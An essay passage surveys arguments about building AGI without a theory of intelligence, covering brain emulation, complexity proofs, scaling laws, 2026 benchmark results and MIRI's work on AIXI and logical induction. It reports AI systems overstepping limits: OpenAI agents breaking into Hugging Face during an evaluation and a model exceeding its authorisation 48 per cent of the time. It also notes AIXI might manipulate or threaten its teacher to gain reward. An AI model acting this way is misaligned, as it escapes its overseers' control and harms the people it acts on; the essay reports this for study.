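People might also get a mind without understanding it by copying one. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, describe how this could work. Technicians would scan a brain in fine detail, convert the scan into a software model and run it. An emulation has to reproduce the brain's internal causes as well as its outward behaviour. If *x*(*t*) is the state of the brain at time *t*, *I* is the input from the senses and *f* is the rule that takes the brain from one moment to the next, then

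*x*(*t* + 1) = *f*(*I*, *x*(*t*))

To emulate a brain, the technicians need its state at one moment and the rule for how that state changes. The rule can be local, specifying only how each small part responds to its neighbours. Sandberg and Bostrom think it is entirely possible to know all the parts and their interactions without any insight into how these produce intelligence.

Copying a brain still requires a great deal of knowledge, because the technicians must know which details they can leave out. A model of a laser can be accurate without tracking individual atoms, because the laser's large-scale behaviour doesn't depend on their exact movements, but a model of a turbulent fluid has to include the small swirls. If no level of detail in the brain can safely be ignored, emulation is infeasible in practice. Most experts at a 2007 workshop in Oxford guessed that a model would need at least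 the firing of individual neurons, and perhaps their electrical and chemical states. They thought that building one would require scanning the brain at a resolution of 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres.

The technicians must also be able to tell from a scan what each part does. In 1986 biologists published the complete wiring of the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons. More than twenty years later they still lacked detailed measurements of how those neurons behave electrically, so they knew the wiring but not the rule *f*. Checking an emulation also requires knowing what the original brain does. Emulation would therefore take detailed knowledge of neurons and some knowledge of behaviour, but no theory of intelligence.

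Researchers have since moved from worms to flies, and in 2024 they published a map of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections. Philip Shiu and colleagues used the map to build a working model. When they activated its sugar-sensing or water-sensing neurons, the model correctly predicted which other neurons respond to taste and are needed to start feeding, as Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body* reports. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems claimed to have connected the model to a simulated body that walks, feeds and grooms itself.

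DigitalToo's *La mosca virtual con cerebro real* (2026) describes what the team had to add to the wiring. Each neuron follows the same simple equation: it adds up incoming signals, gradually loses charge and fires when the total reaches a threshold. An AI system inferred whether each connection excites or inhibits, and a separate model supplied the visual input. The team controlled the body through a handful of output neurons, including a pair for turning, one neuron for forward speed and another for extending the mouthparts. These choices rely on what biologists already knew about flies, and it is hard to tell how much of the behaviour comes from them. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, Eon had not released the new part of the work, the connection between brain and body.

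Later in 2026, after the release of a map of a male fly's entire central nervous system, programmers posted videos of virtual flies playing video games. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault examined how they worked in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) and concluded that nobody has uploaded a fly. Most of the demonstrations whose code he could find did not run the full loop from sensation to movement. The game-playing fly was overtrained on a single song and made little use of its visual input.

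So emulation remains a strong argument in principle, but little of it has been demonstrated. It might have a safety advantage over evolution, because a faithful copy of a trustworthy person should be about as trustworthy as that person, at least at first. A copy with small errors might not be, and people without a theory of intelligence could struggle to tell which errors matter.

### David Deutsch's claim that philosophy must come first

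The physicist David Deutsch agrees that a computer could run a mind, but he denies that anyone will create one without new philosophy. He made the case in an essay that the Oxford Martin School (2012) published in abridged form. He argues that a general-purpose computer with enough time and memory can emulate any physical object to any level of detail. Since brains are physical objects, he concludes that AGI must be possible.

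Deutsch argues that people lack an account of how minds create new explanations. He follows the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that knowledge grows by conjecture and criticism. People guess at an explanation and then look for what is wrong with it, rather than extracting it from observations or absorbing it by instruction. On this view, a program that turns experiences and rewards into behaviour is the wrong kind of program for an AGI, and nobody who ignores Popper can even specify what an AGI should do. Deutsch calls the problem "a matter of philosophy, not computer science or neurophysiology".

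He thinks only one idea may be missing, though it would have to be one of the best ideas ever. Humans can create explanations, unlike apes, so he reasons that the information needed for this ability must be in the relatively few differences between human and chimpanzee DNA.

But this genetic argument also supports the view that search can find a mind. If a few changes to DNA were enough, then blind variation and selection found them within about 6 million years, without any philosophy. Deutsch could reply that evolution had vast numbers of trials, or was extraordinarily lucky, and that programmers cannot count on either. That reply would weaken his claim from saying that programmers need philosophy to saying that they are unlikely to succeed without it. His premise about computers also implies that people could run a copied brain without knowing how it creates anything. A philosophical advance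 may be necessary for designing a mind, but he has not shown that every route to AGI requires one.

Deutsch also argued from the field's record, writing that nobody in 2012 was any better at programming an AGI than Turing would have been. Language models make that harder to maintain, but his supporters don't count them as progress towards AGI. Deutsch holds that progress in AI is not progress in AGI, according to a summary of his talk *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*. A forum post, *Why I no longer find rationalist AI safety arguments*, argues that language models only remix their training text and never originate explanations, so making them larger will not produce AGI. People can check case by case whether a model has produced a new explanation, and Popper's philosophy does not settle the answer in advance.

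Deutsch opposes alignment in Ngo's sense of obedience. He argues that a program that cannot break its predetermined constraints lacks creativity, and so isn't an AGI. He thinks an AGI would be a person, and that forcing it to obey would be slavery. He also thinks this would fail, since "creative beings cannot be enslaved forever". He would rather educate AGIs, argue with them and let both sides correct their mistakes. Introducing Deutsch's later essay, *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), the book's editor notes that several other contributors would consider such freedom dangerous. Deutsch's approach depends on having time to correct mistakes, which people would not have if the first serious failure of an AGI killed everyone.

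### A proof that learning a mind from data is intractable

Deutsch's case is philosophical, but van Rooij, Guest and other cognitive and computer scientists offer a mathematical one. Their paper *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024) claims to prove that nobody can feasibly create human-like cognition by learning from data.

They begin by defining the learning problem. There is a set *B* of possible behaviours, and for each situation *s* there is a smaller set *B*ₛ of behaviours that a human might show. An engineer can draw examples of situations and human behaviour from a distribution *D*. The engineer must find a program *A*, no longer than some fixed length, such that for situations drawn from *D*

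Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ| / |*B*| + ε

The fraction on the right is the score a program would get by picking a behaviour at random, and ε is a small margin. So the program only has to do slightly better than chance. If there are two possible behaviours and a human would show just one of them, a score of 51 per cent could be enough.

A method counts as tractable if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input. A method that takes 2ⁿ steps on an input of length n is intractable, and needs about 10³⁰ steps when n is only 100. The proof shows that a tractable method for this learning problem would also solve a problem that computer scientists know to be hard.

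1. Shuichi Hirahara, a computer scientist, studied the following problem. Someone supplies a fast program that generates strings of bits, each with a label of 0 or 1. Either some short program gets every label right, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The task is to decide which. Hirahara proved that this is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for it would yield fast methods for a huge class of other problems. Most computer scientists believe that no such methods exist.
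2. Treat the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours. Hirahara's problem now has the same form as the engineer's.
3. Suppose the engineer has a fast learning method that always works, and apply it to the strings. If a short program gets every label right, the method must return a program that beats chance. If no short program beats chance, the method can't return one that does.
4. Test the returned program on new strings. In 40,000 trials, a program that is right half the time will usually score within half a percentage point of 50 per cent, so one that is right 51 per cent of the time stands out.
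5. The result of the test answers Hirahara's question. So a fast learning method that always works would quickly solve an NP-hard problem, and if the common belief is right, there is no such method.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable" and that any AI systems built in the short run are "at best decoys".

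Michael Guerzhoy disputes this in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024). The informal argument is about the distribution of human behaviour, but the proof lets *D* be any distribution that a fast program can generate. Some of those distributions have patterns that are extremely hard to find. For example, a strong cipher with a secret key could compute the labels. A short program containing the key would get every label right, but nobody expects a learner to discover the key from examples. A method for learning human-like behaviour doesn't have to work on distributions like these.

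To repair the proof, van Rooij and colleagues would have to show that human behaviour is one of the hard cases. Guerzhoy sees two barriers to this. The researchers would need to define "human-like" precisely, and they would have to account for every learning system's bias towards some patterns over others. This bias can make a problem much easier or harder, as the experiments on addition showed.

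Guerzhoy's objection succeeds. If NP-hard problems can't be solved quickly, as is commonly believed, the theorem rules out a fast method that is guaranteed to learn from every distribution that a short program fits, but not a method that works on human behaviour and fails on ciphers. The theorem also doesn't apply to copying a brain, which doesn't involve learning from examples of behaviour. Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved the opposite, and he agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved AGI inevitable.

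Even if the proof worked, it would not show that people need a theory of intelligence, because it covers every learning method, including those devised by people who understand minds. Neerlandistiek (2024), reporting on a talk by van Rooij, says the problem is NP-hard "without additional assumptions on the class of models". A theory of intelligence might supply good assumptions and so narrow the search, but engineers might also find, by trial and error, a network design that narrows it.

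Van Rooij would prefer that researchers stop trying to build minds and use AI to develop theories of cognition. But that task faces a similar barrier. She and three colleagues proved in another paper, *How Hard is Cognitive Science?*, that working out the mental processes behind observed behaviour is intractable, and in some cases impossible for any computer, even with perfect and complete data. Against Professional Philosophy's *Intractability in Cognitive Science* (2025) summarises the result. Scientists looking for a theory of the mind and engineers trying to learn a mind from data can still hope to succeed if human minds are easier to work out than the hardest cases in the proof.

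## Language models and scaling: capability without a theory

Developers of language models train networks on an enormous record of human behaviour, an attempt at roughly what van Rooij and colleagues call intractable. The developers have no theorem showing that this will produce human-level intelligence. Their confidence comes partly from the history of AI, in which methods that used more computation repeatedly beat methods that used more human knowledge, and partly from measurements of how language models improve as they grow.

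### The bitter lesson

The best-known statement of the historical argument is *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay by Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training a system by trial and error, using rewards). Sutton (2019) argued that general methods that exploit computation eventually outperform other methods by a large margin, because computation keeps getting cheaper. If computers never improved, researchers could make a program better only by adding knowledge to it. But computers do improve, and the added knowledge tends to complicate the program in ways that stop it from using the extra power.

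Sutton's first example was chess. A search program tries every legal move, then every reply, and so on, and scores the positions it reaches. A chess position allows about 35 moves, so looking six moves ahead means examining about 35⁶, or nearly two billion, positions, although good programs can skip many of them. Most chess researchers wanted programs to use an understanding of the special structure of chess rather than search this way. But the program that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 relied on massive search and special hardware. Sutton recalls those researchers objecting that brute force was not a general strategy and that people don't play chess that way.

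Go took another 20 years. A Go position allows about 250 moves, so looking six moves ahead means considering about 240 trillion positions. It is also hard to tell from the board who is winning. Researchers tried to avoid search by building in human knowledge of the game. Programs became much stronger once they learned to score positions by playing against themselves and combined this with search. Sutton groups learning with search because both turn extra computation into better play.

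In the 1970s, the American defence research agency DARPA ran a speech recognition competition. Some entrants built in knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. Others used hidden Markov models, which are statistical models that treat speech as a chain of unseen states. They estimate from data how likely each state is to follow another and to produce a given sound. The statistical systems won, and neural networks later did better with even less built-in knowledge. Vision researchers similarly used to write programs that searched an image for edges or simple solid shapes, but neural networks that learn what to look for have replaced those programs.

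Sutton concluded that the contents of minds are endlessly complex, so researchers should stop looking for simple ways to describe space, objects or other agents and build only the methods that can discover such things. He would agree with the point of Yudkowsky's parable that typing in facts one by one is hopeless, but he draws the opposite conclusion about machines that learn. His argument counts against a theory of intelligence that lists what a mind should contain, but not against a theory of how learning and search work, which might make the methods he recommends more powerful.

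### Brooks's reply

The roboticist Rodney Brooks answered six days later in *A Better Lesson* (2019), arguing that human design had moved to other parts of the system. His main example was the convolutional network, then the standard tool for labelling images. It slides the same small detector across the whole picture, so it can recognise an object wherever it appears. A detector that covers 3 by 3 pixels needs nine weights for each colour channel, while a unit connected to every pixel of a 1,000-by-1,000 image needs a million. What that unit learns about one corner also doesn't carry over to another. People chose the sliding detector because they already knew that objects can appear anywhere. According to Brooks, making a network learn this would multiply the computation needed for training many times over.

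Brooks also described a network for self-driving cars that mistook a stop sign with some tape on it for a speed limit sign. People don't make that mistake, because they know stop signs are red and can recognise red under different lighting. A developer could collect enough labelled pictures to teach the network about colour, but then people would be putting the knowledge into the labels. Brooks called this "sleight of hand". For most problems, people also had to choose the network's structure and training procedure.

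He also objected to how much data and power networks need. Children can learn from a handful of examples what a network learns from millions. The computers in a self-driving car used about 2,500 watts, compared with 20 for a human brain, and chips were no longer improving at the old rate.

Sutton had acknowledged that vision networks use convolution, so he and Brooks mostly disagree about how much such design matters. A reader commenting on Brooks's post suggested building in knowledge that rules out wrong solutions without ruling out right ones. Convolution seems to be knowledge of this kind, while a fixed list of shapes to look for is not.

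Language models weaken Brooks's point about labels, because a network can learn to predict the next word from unlabelled text. But people still wrote the text and designed the transformer. His warning about cost was partly right, because only very well-funded organisations can train the largest models, though cost has not stopped them from buying more chips.

### A scaling law for language models

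Sutton's essay gives a reason to expect more computation to help, but no estimate of how much. A scaling law provides that estimate with a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts a model's error from its size, the amount of data it is trained on or the computation used to train it.

In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that the error of language models falls smoothly as model size, training text and computation grow. They advised a developer with ten times as much computation to make the model 5.5 times as large but use only 1.8 times as much text. Developers followed this advice, building very large models and training most of them on about 300 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

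This advice turned out to be wrong. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) reported results from more than 400 models and found that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion. Kaplan's team had used the same training schedule for every model, which made training on smaller amounts of text look less effective than it is and contributed to their conclusion that size should grow faster than data. Hoffmann and colleagues tested their finding by training a model called Chinchilla with about the same computation as an earlier model, Gopher, but a quarter of the parameters (weights) and more than four times the text. Chinchilla did better than Gopher on a wide range of tests.

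One of their three methods was to fit this formula:

*L* = 1.69 + 406.4 / *N*^0.34 + 410.7 / *D*^0.28

*N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of tokens in training, and *L* is the loss, the average error in predicting the next token. The loss is the average of −ln *p* over the text, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The first term, 1.69, is the error that even a perfect predictor would make, because text is never fully predictable. The second term is the error added by the model's limited size, and the third is the error added by its limited training.

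Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The size penalty is therefore 0.083 and the data penalty 0.163, which gives a loss of about 1.94. Since *e*^1.94 is about 7, the model's average uncertainty is about that of a choice among seven equally likely tokens. Each further improvement of the same size requires a larger increase in scale. To halve the data penalty, a developer would need about twelve times as much text.

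Two years later, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found that these coefficients were off. They didn't have the original data, so they recovered 240 training runs from the positions and colours of the dots in a published chart. Their own fit was

*L* = 1.8172 + 482.01 / *N*^0.3478 + 2085.43 / *D*^0.3658

The two formulas give similar totals for the two models but divide them up differently.

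| Fit | Model | Unavoidable error | Size penalty | Data penalty | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Gopher | 1.690 | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 |
| 2022 | Chinchilla | 1.690 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| 2024 | Gopher | 1.817 | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.00 |
| 2024 | Chinchilla | 1.817 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.97 |

The difference matters when a developer decides how to divide a fixed budget. Training takes about 6*ND* arithmetic operations, so a model with 1 per cent more parameters must make do with about 1 per cent less text. If α is the exponent on *N* and β the exponent on *D*, this change cuts the size penalty by about α per cent and raises the data penalty by about β per cent. At the best split, the two effects cancel:

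α × size penalty = β × data penalty

For Chinchilla, the 2022 formula gives 0.028 on the left side and 0.046 on the right, which implies that the model should have been smaller and trained on more text. The formula's best ratio is around 70 tokens per parameter, but Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla on 20, and their other two methods supported 20. The 2024 formula gives about 0.028 on both sides, so 20 is about right.

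Besiroglu and colleagues traced the problem to two mistakes. The paper had rounded one exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data penalty by about 13 per cent at 100 billion tokens. The fitting program had also stopped too early, because the team averaged the errors over its runs instead of adding them up. One of the original paper's lead authors confirmed this. The early stopping also made the results look far too certain, since a range as narrow as the published one would have required some 600,000 training runs.

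### What a loss formula leaves out

Nobody knows why the loss follows a power law. Simon and colleagues list several candidate explanations, such as the structure of the data or of the tasks within it, but no theory can reliably predict the exponents. Statistical theory suggested the three-part form of the Chinchilla formula, and results for simpler cases suggested exponents of about a half, but the fitted exponents were well below that. Scaling laws therefore mostly describe how models behave without explaining why, and developers can't tell from first principles when the laws will stop holding.

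*Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted the formula to small training runs and used it to predict the loss of runs with up to 50 times the computation. The formula fits well when it is fitted to runs across the whole range, but its predictions got worse as the gap grew. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the rule of 20 tokens per parameter minimises only the training loss for a fixed training budget. Developers often train a small model on far more text than the rule recommends, because a small model is cheaper to run.

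A developer who could predict the loss perfectly would still not know which abilities a model will have. The loss is an average over all kinds of text. A model could lower it by improving its spelling, its knowledge of football or its reasoning, and an important skill may affect so few tokens that learning it hardly changes the average. Similarly, the small addition network's average score barely showed its failure on long chains of carries. Chinchilla answered 67.5 per cent of the questions correctly on MMLU, a broad exam for language models, over 7 percentage points more than Gopher. Hoffmann and colleagues could not have calculated that score from the loss formula and had to give the model the exam.

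The formula also doesn't predict a model's goals. Training text includes writing by honest people and swindlers, and a good predictor must be able to continue both. A low loss doesn't show which of them the model will resemble once it can act for itself. Developers find that out by testing. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during an evaluation. OpenAI then built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond what it was authorised to do. One model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 48 per cent of the time without its usual safeguards, and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, never did. The test was OpenAI's own and covered only one kind of misbehaviour, and no scaling law predicted either result.

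### Benchmark results in 2026

Systems built this way have improved very fast on tests designed to be hard for them. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) introduced a set of small video games on a coloured grid. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the aim by trying things. The games use no words, numbers or familiar symbols, so that general knowledge helps little. Ordinary people with no practice can solve all of them.

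The score rewards efficiency. If a typical good human player needs *h* actions to finish a level and the AI needs *a*, the AI gets

(*h* / *a*)²

for that level, up to a cap. An AI that takes twice as many actions as the human earns 25 per cent. Later levels also count for more. In a game with five levels, the first contributes only a fifteenth of the total, so an AI that finished just the introductory level of every game as efficiently as a person would score 6.7 per cent. When the test came out in March 2026, the best model scored 0.50 per cent, according to the revised paper.

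In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 with ARC Prize's Standard harness, according to the organisation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. A harness is the software that connects a model to a task, and this one lets every model carry forward the notes it selects. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8 per cent with the same harness, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. A much-repeated figure of 99.9 per cent came from a different harness, which uses OpenAI's own features for managing the model's memory.

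With OpenAI's memory features, Astra used fewer actions than the median human player on 96 per cent of the levels, although the designers had expected AI to need much more exploration than people even when it solved a game. It wrote itself compact notes, in a kind of algebra, on where objects were and what each control did. But the run that scored 99.9 per cent was expensive, at about $19,000 for 55 games. Human testers earned about $13 for each game they tried, plus a $5 bonus for each one they completed.

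ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI, and its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". The foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and it regards Astra's result as meaningful progress towards that. But the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. The foundation had said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI.

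Scores in mathematics have risen similarly. FrontierMath is a set of unpublished problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. In July 2025 the best model solved about 5 per cent of Tier 4. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved 13 per cent in a single run in a later round. OpenAI reports 98 per cent for Astra. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, from the Chinese outlet QbitAI (September 2026), gives 97.6 per cent and adds that Astra later solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Epoch corrected the problem set between the early and late results, so the figures are not exactly comparable.

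OpenAI's access to FrontierMath problems and solutions is unlikely to explain the whole rise in scores. OpenAI paid for the benchmark and could see 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems with their solutions, but five of the eight problems that GPT-5 Pro solved over two runs were among the 20 that Epoch had held back. Astra's score is so high that it must have solved nearly all of the held-back problems still in the set.

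PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Claude Fable 5.2, a newer model, now leads an index that compares models across many tasks.

### New ideas without a theory of intelligence

The evidence supports the claim that developers made this progress without a theory of intelligence. Simon and colleagues, who want such work to become more scientific, describe current training methods as mostly the product of trial and error. But the history of the ARC tests contradicts the separate claim that developers needed no new ideas and only had to make their models larger.

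The first ARC test, from 2019, consists of puzzles in which a person sees a few pairs of coloured grids and works out the rule that turns one into the other. For five years, language models got larger and better at most things but improved little on this test. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, models that answer immediately still did badly on these puzzles in March 2026, whatever their size. Models improved when they began to reason at length before answering. Researchers had found in 2022 that a model solves more problems if it writes out intermediate steps, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting. OpenAI later built this into its o1 and o3 models.

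Having language models write out intermediate steps was a new engineering idea, and it worked before anyone could fully explain why. Nobody derived it from a general theory of reasoning, though it arguably contains a small piece of one, since people have always known that hard problems are easier to solve on paper. It fits both Sutton's lesson, because a model that reasons for longer uses more computation, and Brooks's, because a person had to think of it.

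The software around a model can matter as much as the model. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol improved when it could keep its earlier reasoning and compress long histories. The effect was even larger for Astra, which scored between 17.5 and 62.7 per cent on the Standard harness, depending on how much it reasoned. With OpenAI's memory features, it scored at least 96.7 per cent at every setting, even with reasoning switched off.

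But human design helps on many tasks only if it is general. Before the launch, ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses around three of its public games, then tested the harnesses on games the researchers had not seen. One harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game, but on another game the model scored 0 with or without it. Sutton described this pattern, in which built-in knowledge brings a quick gain that doesn't carry over. OpenAI's memory features, which contain no knowledge of the games, helped on nearly all of them.

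### Doubts that scaling will reach AGI

Several prominent sceptics accept that people can build AGI without first having a theory of intelligence, but think language models lack something important. The clearest case is LeCun, who had cited steam engines in defence of building first. He argues that text leaves out most of what people and animals know about the physical world. He estimates that a four-year-old has taken in at least as much data through the eyes as the largest language models get from text. He left Meta in 2025 to start a company that works on "world models". These would learn from video and other sensory data to predict what will happen next, and would plan by comparing the predicted results of different actions.

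Sutton doesn't regard language models as a clear example of his own lesson. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he granted that they use massive computation but said they also build in a great deal of human knowledge. On this point he is close to Brooks. In Sutton's view, a language model learns what a person would say, while an intelligent agent has a goal, acts, sees what happens and learns from it. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake language models, much as chess programs based on search overtook those built on human knowledge of the game.

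Ilya Sutskever's doubts carry weight because he helped to start the era of scaling as a co-founder of OpenAI. He told Patel in November 2025 that 2012 to 2020 had been an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and that the field was returning to research, now with very large computers. He did not believe another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. His main concern was that models generalise far worse than people. He compared them to a student who has practised for programming contests for 10,000 hours and wins them, but will probably have a less successful career than a gifted student who practised for 100 hours.

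*ARC-AGI-3* makes the related argument that reasoning models do well where they already know the subject and a program can check their answers during training, as in coding. People can reason about things they know little about. The paper also warns that developers can generate millions of puzzles similar to a public test and train on them. It suggests that this happened with the earlier ARC tests, by accident or on purpose. A Gemini model, for example, used the tests' colour numbering in its reasoning without having been told it.

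Astra's results came after all these arguments, and they weaken some of them. A system that masters unfamiliar games in fewer moves than most people is not merely repeating what it has read, unless it practised on very similar games, which outsiders cannot easily rule out. Sutskever's claim about poor generalisation now needs evidence from less tidy settings. LeCun's argument is mostly unaffected, because the games use grids of coloured squares, which reveal little about the physical world. Sutton's is only partly affected, because Astra learned each game from experience but kept what it learned in notes, and its weights did not change.

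The best-known survey of researchers' opinions also predates Astra. In March 2025, a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a survey of 475 people, most of them academics, in a report on the future of AI research. When asked how likely it was that scaling up current AI approaches would yield AGI, 76 per cent answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely". The respondents chose to take part, so they may not represent the field, and some may have changed their minds since. The question also covered only scaling, so a researcher who thinks AGI needs just one more engineering idea and one who thinks it needs a complete theory of intelligence could both have answered "unlikely".

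## MIRI's attempt to find the theory first

MIRI's agent foundations research was the most sustained attempt to work out a theory of intelligence for the sake of safety. A candidate theory already existed, and much of MIRI's work began from the faults of that theory.

### AIXI, an agent with unlimited computing power

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed an ideal agent called AIXI in 2000. AIXI acts over a fixed number of cycles, *m*. In cycle *k* it takes an action *a*ₖ, and its environment returns an observation *o*ₖ and a number *r*ₖ, the reward. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the rule for choosing actions on one line. It is easier to read on two:

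*w* = Σ 2^(−ℓ(*q*)), summed over every program *q* for which *U*(*q*, *a*₁…*a*ₘ) = *o*₁*r*₁…*o*ₘ*r*ₘ

*a*ₖ = arg max(*a*ₖ) Σ(*o*ₖ*r*ₖ) … max(*a*ₘ) Σ(*o*ₘ*r*ₘ) (*r*ₖ + … + *r*ₘ) × *w*

*U* is a universal computer, which can run any program. Each program *q* is a guess about the environment that takes the agent's actions and outputs observations and rewards. ℓ(*q*) is the program's length in bits, and each extra bit halves its weight. Programs that contradict what has happened so far drop out. For each possible future, *w* is the combined weight of the programs that would produce it.

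In the second line, the brackets after each "max" and "Σ" show what it ranges over, and "arg max" picks the action with the highest score. The score is the sum of future rewards, weighted by *w*. Maximising and summing alternate because AIXI chooses its own actions but has to average over the environment's responses.

Suppose one cycle remains and two programs still fit the past. Under a 20-bit program, the left button gives a reward of 1 and the right button gives nothing. Under a 23-bit program, the left button gives nothing and the right button gives a reward of 5. The shorter program has 2³ = 8 times the weight, so left scores 8 × 1 = 8 and right scores 1 × 5 = 5. AIXI therefore presses left, but it would press right if the right button gave 10 instead of 5.

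Hutter and Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, turned the same idea into a scale of intelligence in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). The score of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(μ, π), summed over every computable environment μ

*V*(μ, π) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ, scaled so that no environment gives more than 1. *K*(μ) is the length of the shortest program that produces μ. By this definition, an agent is intelligent if it does well in a wide range of environments, with simpler environments counting more. An environment whose shortest program is ten bits longer counts about a thousandth as much. AIXI has the highest possible score.

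*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments, but rejects using Occam's razor to give simpler environments more weight. The weights also depend on which universal computer one picks, because a program that is short on one machine can be long on another. In 2015 Hutter and Jan Leike proved that a bad choice can make AIXI perform terribly. Hutter had also claimed that no other agent does at least as well as AIXI in every environment and better in some. He and Leike weakened this claim by proving that the same is true of every agent.

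Nobody can run AIXI, because finding *w* would require knowing what every program outputs. Some programs run forever without producing anything, and no general method can detect this. Hutter described AIXI as limit-computable, meaning that a program could keep revising its guess at the right action and eventually settle on it, but nobody could tell when it had. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, note that the exact version may be even harder to compute.

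The scale of intelligence has a similar problem. Legg and Veness (2011) point out in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that building a practical test from it is not straightforward. Rough approximations of AIXI do run, and one learned tic-tac-toe, Pacman and a simple form of poker without being told the rules. Hutter hoped such work would speed up progress towards AGI, but the developers of language models used a different approach.

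### What AIXI leaves out

AIXI's other main fault, which more computing power would not fix, is that it stands outside the world it reasons about. Wyeth and Hutter compare it to a person playing a video game, who sees the screen and presses buttons but is not inside the game. The programs in the formula take actions as input and return observations and rewards, but nothing in them can change the rule that selects the actions.

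If someone is about to drop an anvil on the computer that runs AIXI, AIXI can represent its camera going dark and its rewards falling to zero. It cannot represent its own calculation stopping, and it plans as if it will go on choosing actions afterwards. Hutter guessed that AIXI would avoid drugs because death would leave it little long-term reward. But AIXI could not learn this from its own death, because it could not observe the result.

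Even if these faults were fixed, AIXI would not be safe. It maximises the reward number it receives as input, regardless of what its teacher meant that number to represent. Hutter listed manipulating or threatening the teacher as one way it might get more reward. A complete theory of how to achieve goals could therefore still fail to explain how to give a machine the right ones.

*Embedded Agency* (2019), by MIRI's Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, brings together the problems that arise when an agent is part of the world it acts in. A real AGI would be smaller than the world it models, and parts of that world could change it. It would also have to reason about itself, which makes even simple decisions puzzling.

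A program offered a choice of $5 or $10 might decide by proving statements about its own code. If it will take the $5, then "if I take the $10, I get nothing" is true in ordinary logic, because a false assumption implies anything. If the program proved this statement early enough, it could take the $5 because of it. AIXI avoids this problem by treating its actions as free inputs from outside. An embedded agent needs another way to work out what would happen if it did something it is not going to do, and decision theorists have not agreed on one.

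A related difficulty is that an AI designing a more capable successor cannot check in advance everything the successor will do, so it needs a general reason to trust it. One idea is to require the successor to act only on what it can prove. But Martin Löb showed in 1955 that a consistent mathematical system can prove "if *P* is provable in this system, then *P* is true" only for statements *P* that it can already prove. An AI following this approach therefore could not approve a successor that reasons with the same system as itself. It would have to insist on a weaker system, and each generation would be able to prove less than the last. MIRI's researchers found partial ways around this, but no full solution.

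### Logical induction

MIRI's best-known result concerns logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what follows from what one already knows. Probability theory deals well with a coin nobody has looked at but badly with mathematics. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, for example, that fact follows from basic arithmetic. The laws of probability require anything that follows from a statement to be at least as probable as the statement. A perfect reasoner would therefore have to be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, without calculating anything. But a real AI will need sensible beliefs about calculations it has not had time to finish.

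*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) treats such beliefs as prices in a market. Every day the reasoner posts a price between $0 and $1 for a share in each mathematical statement. A share is worth $1 if the statement is true, so a price of 75 cents means a probability of 75 per cent. A slow theorem-prover keeps adding to a public list of proved statements. The traders are computer programs that buy and sell shares based on past and present prices, and the reasoner has to accept their orders. Each trader's computing time on day *n* may grow no faster than some fixed power of *n*.

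A trader exploits the market if its possible losses have a fixed limit but its possible gains do not. These gains and losses are calculated by valuing its shares under every way of labelling statements true or false that is consistent, by simple logic, with the list of proved statements. A market meets the logical induction criterion if no such trader can exploit it.

Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof arrives on day 10, the trader has risked at most $5. After that, every share it holds or buys is worth $1. By day 1,000 it has made $500, and its profit grows without limit, so this market fails the criterion.

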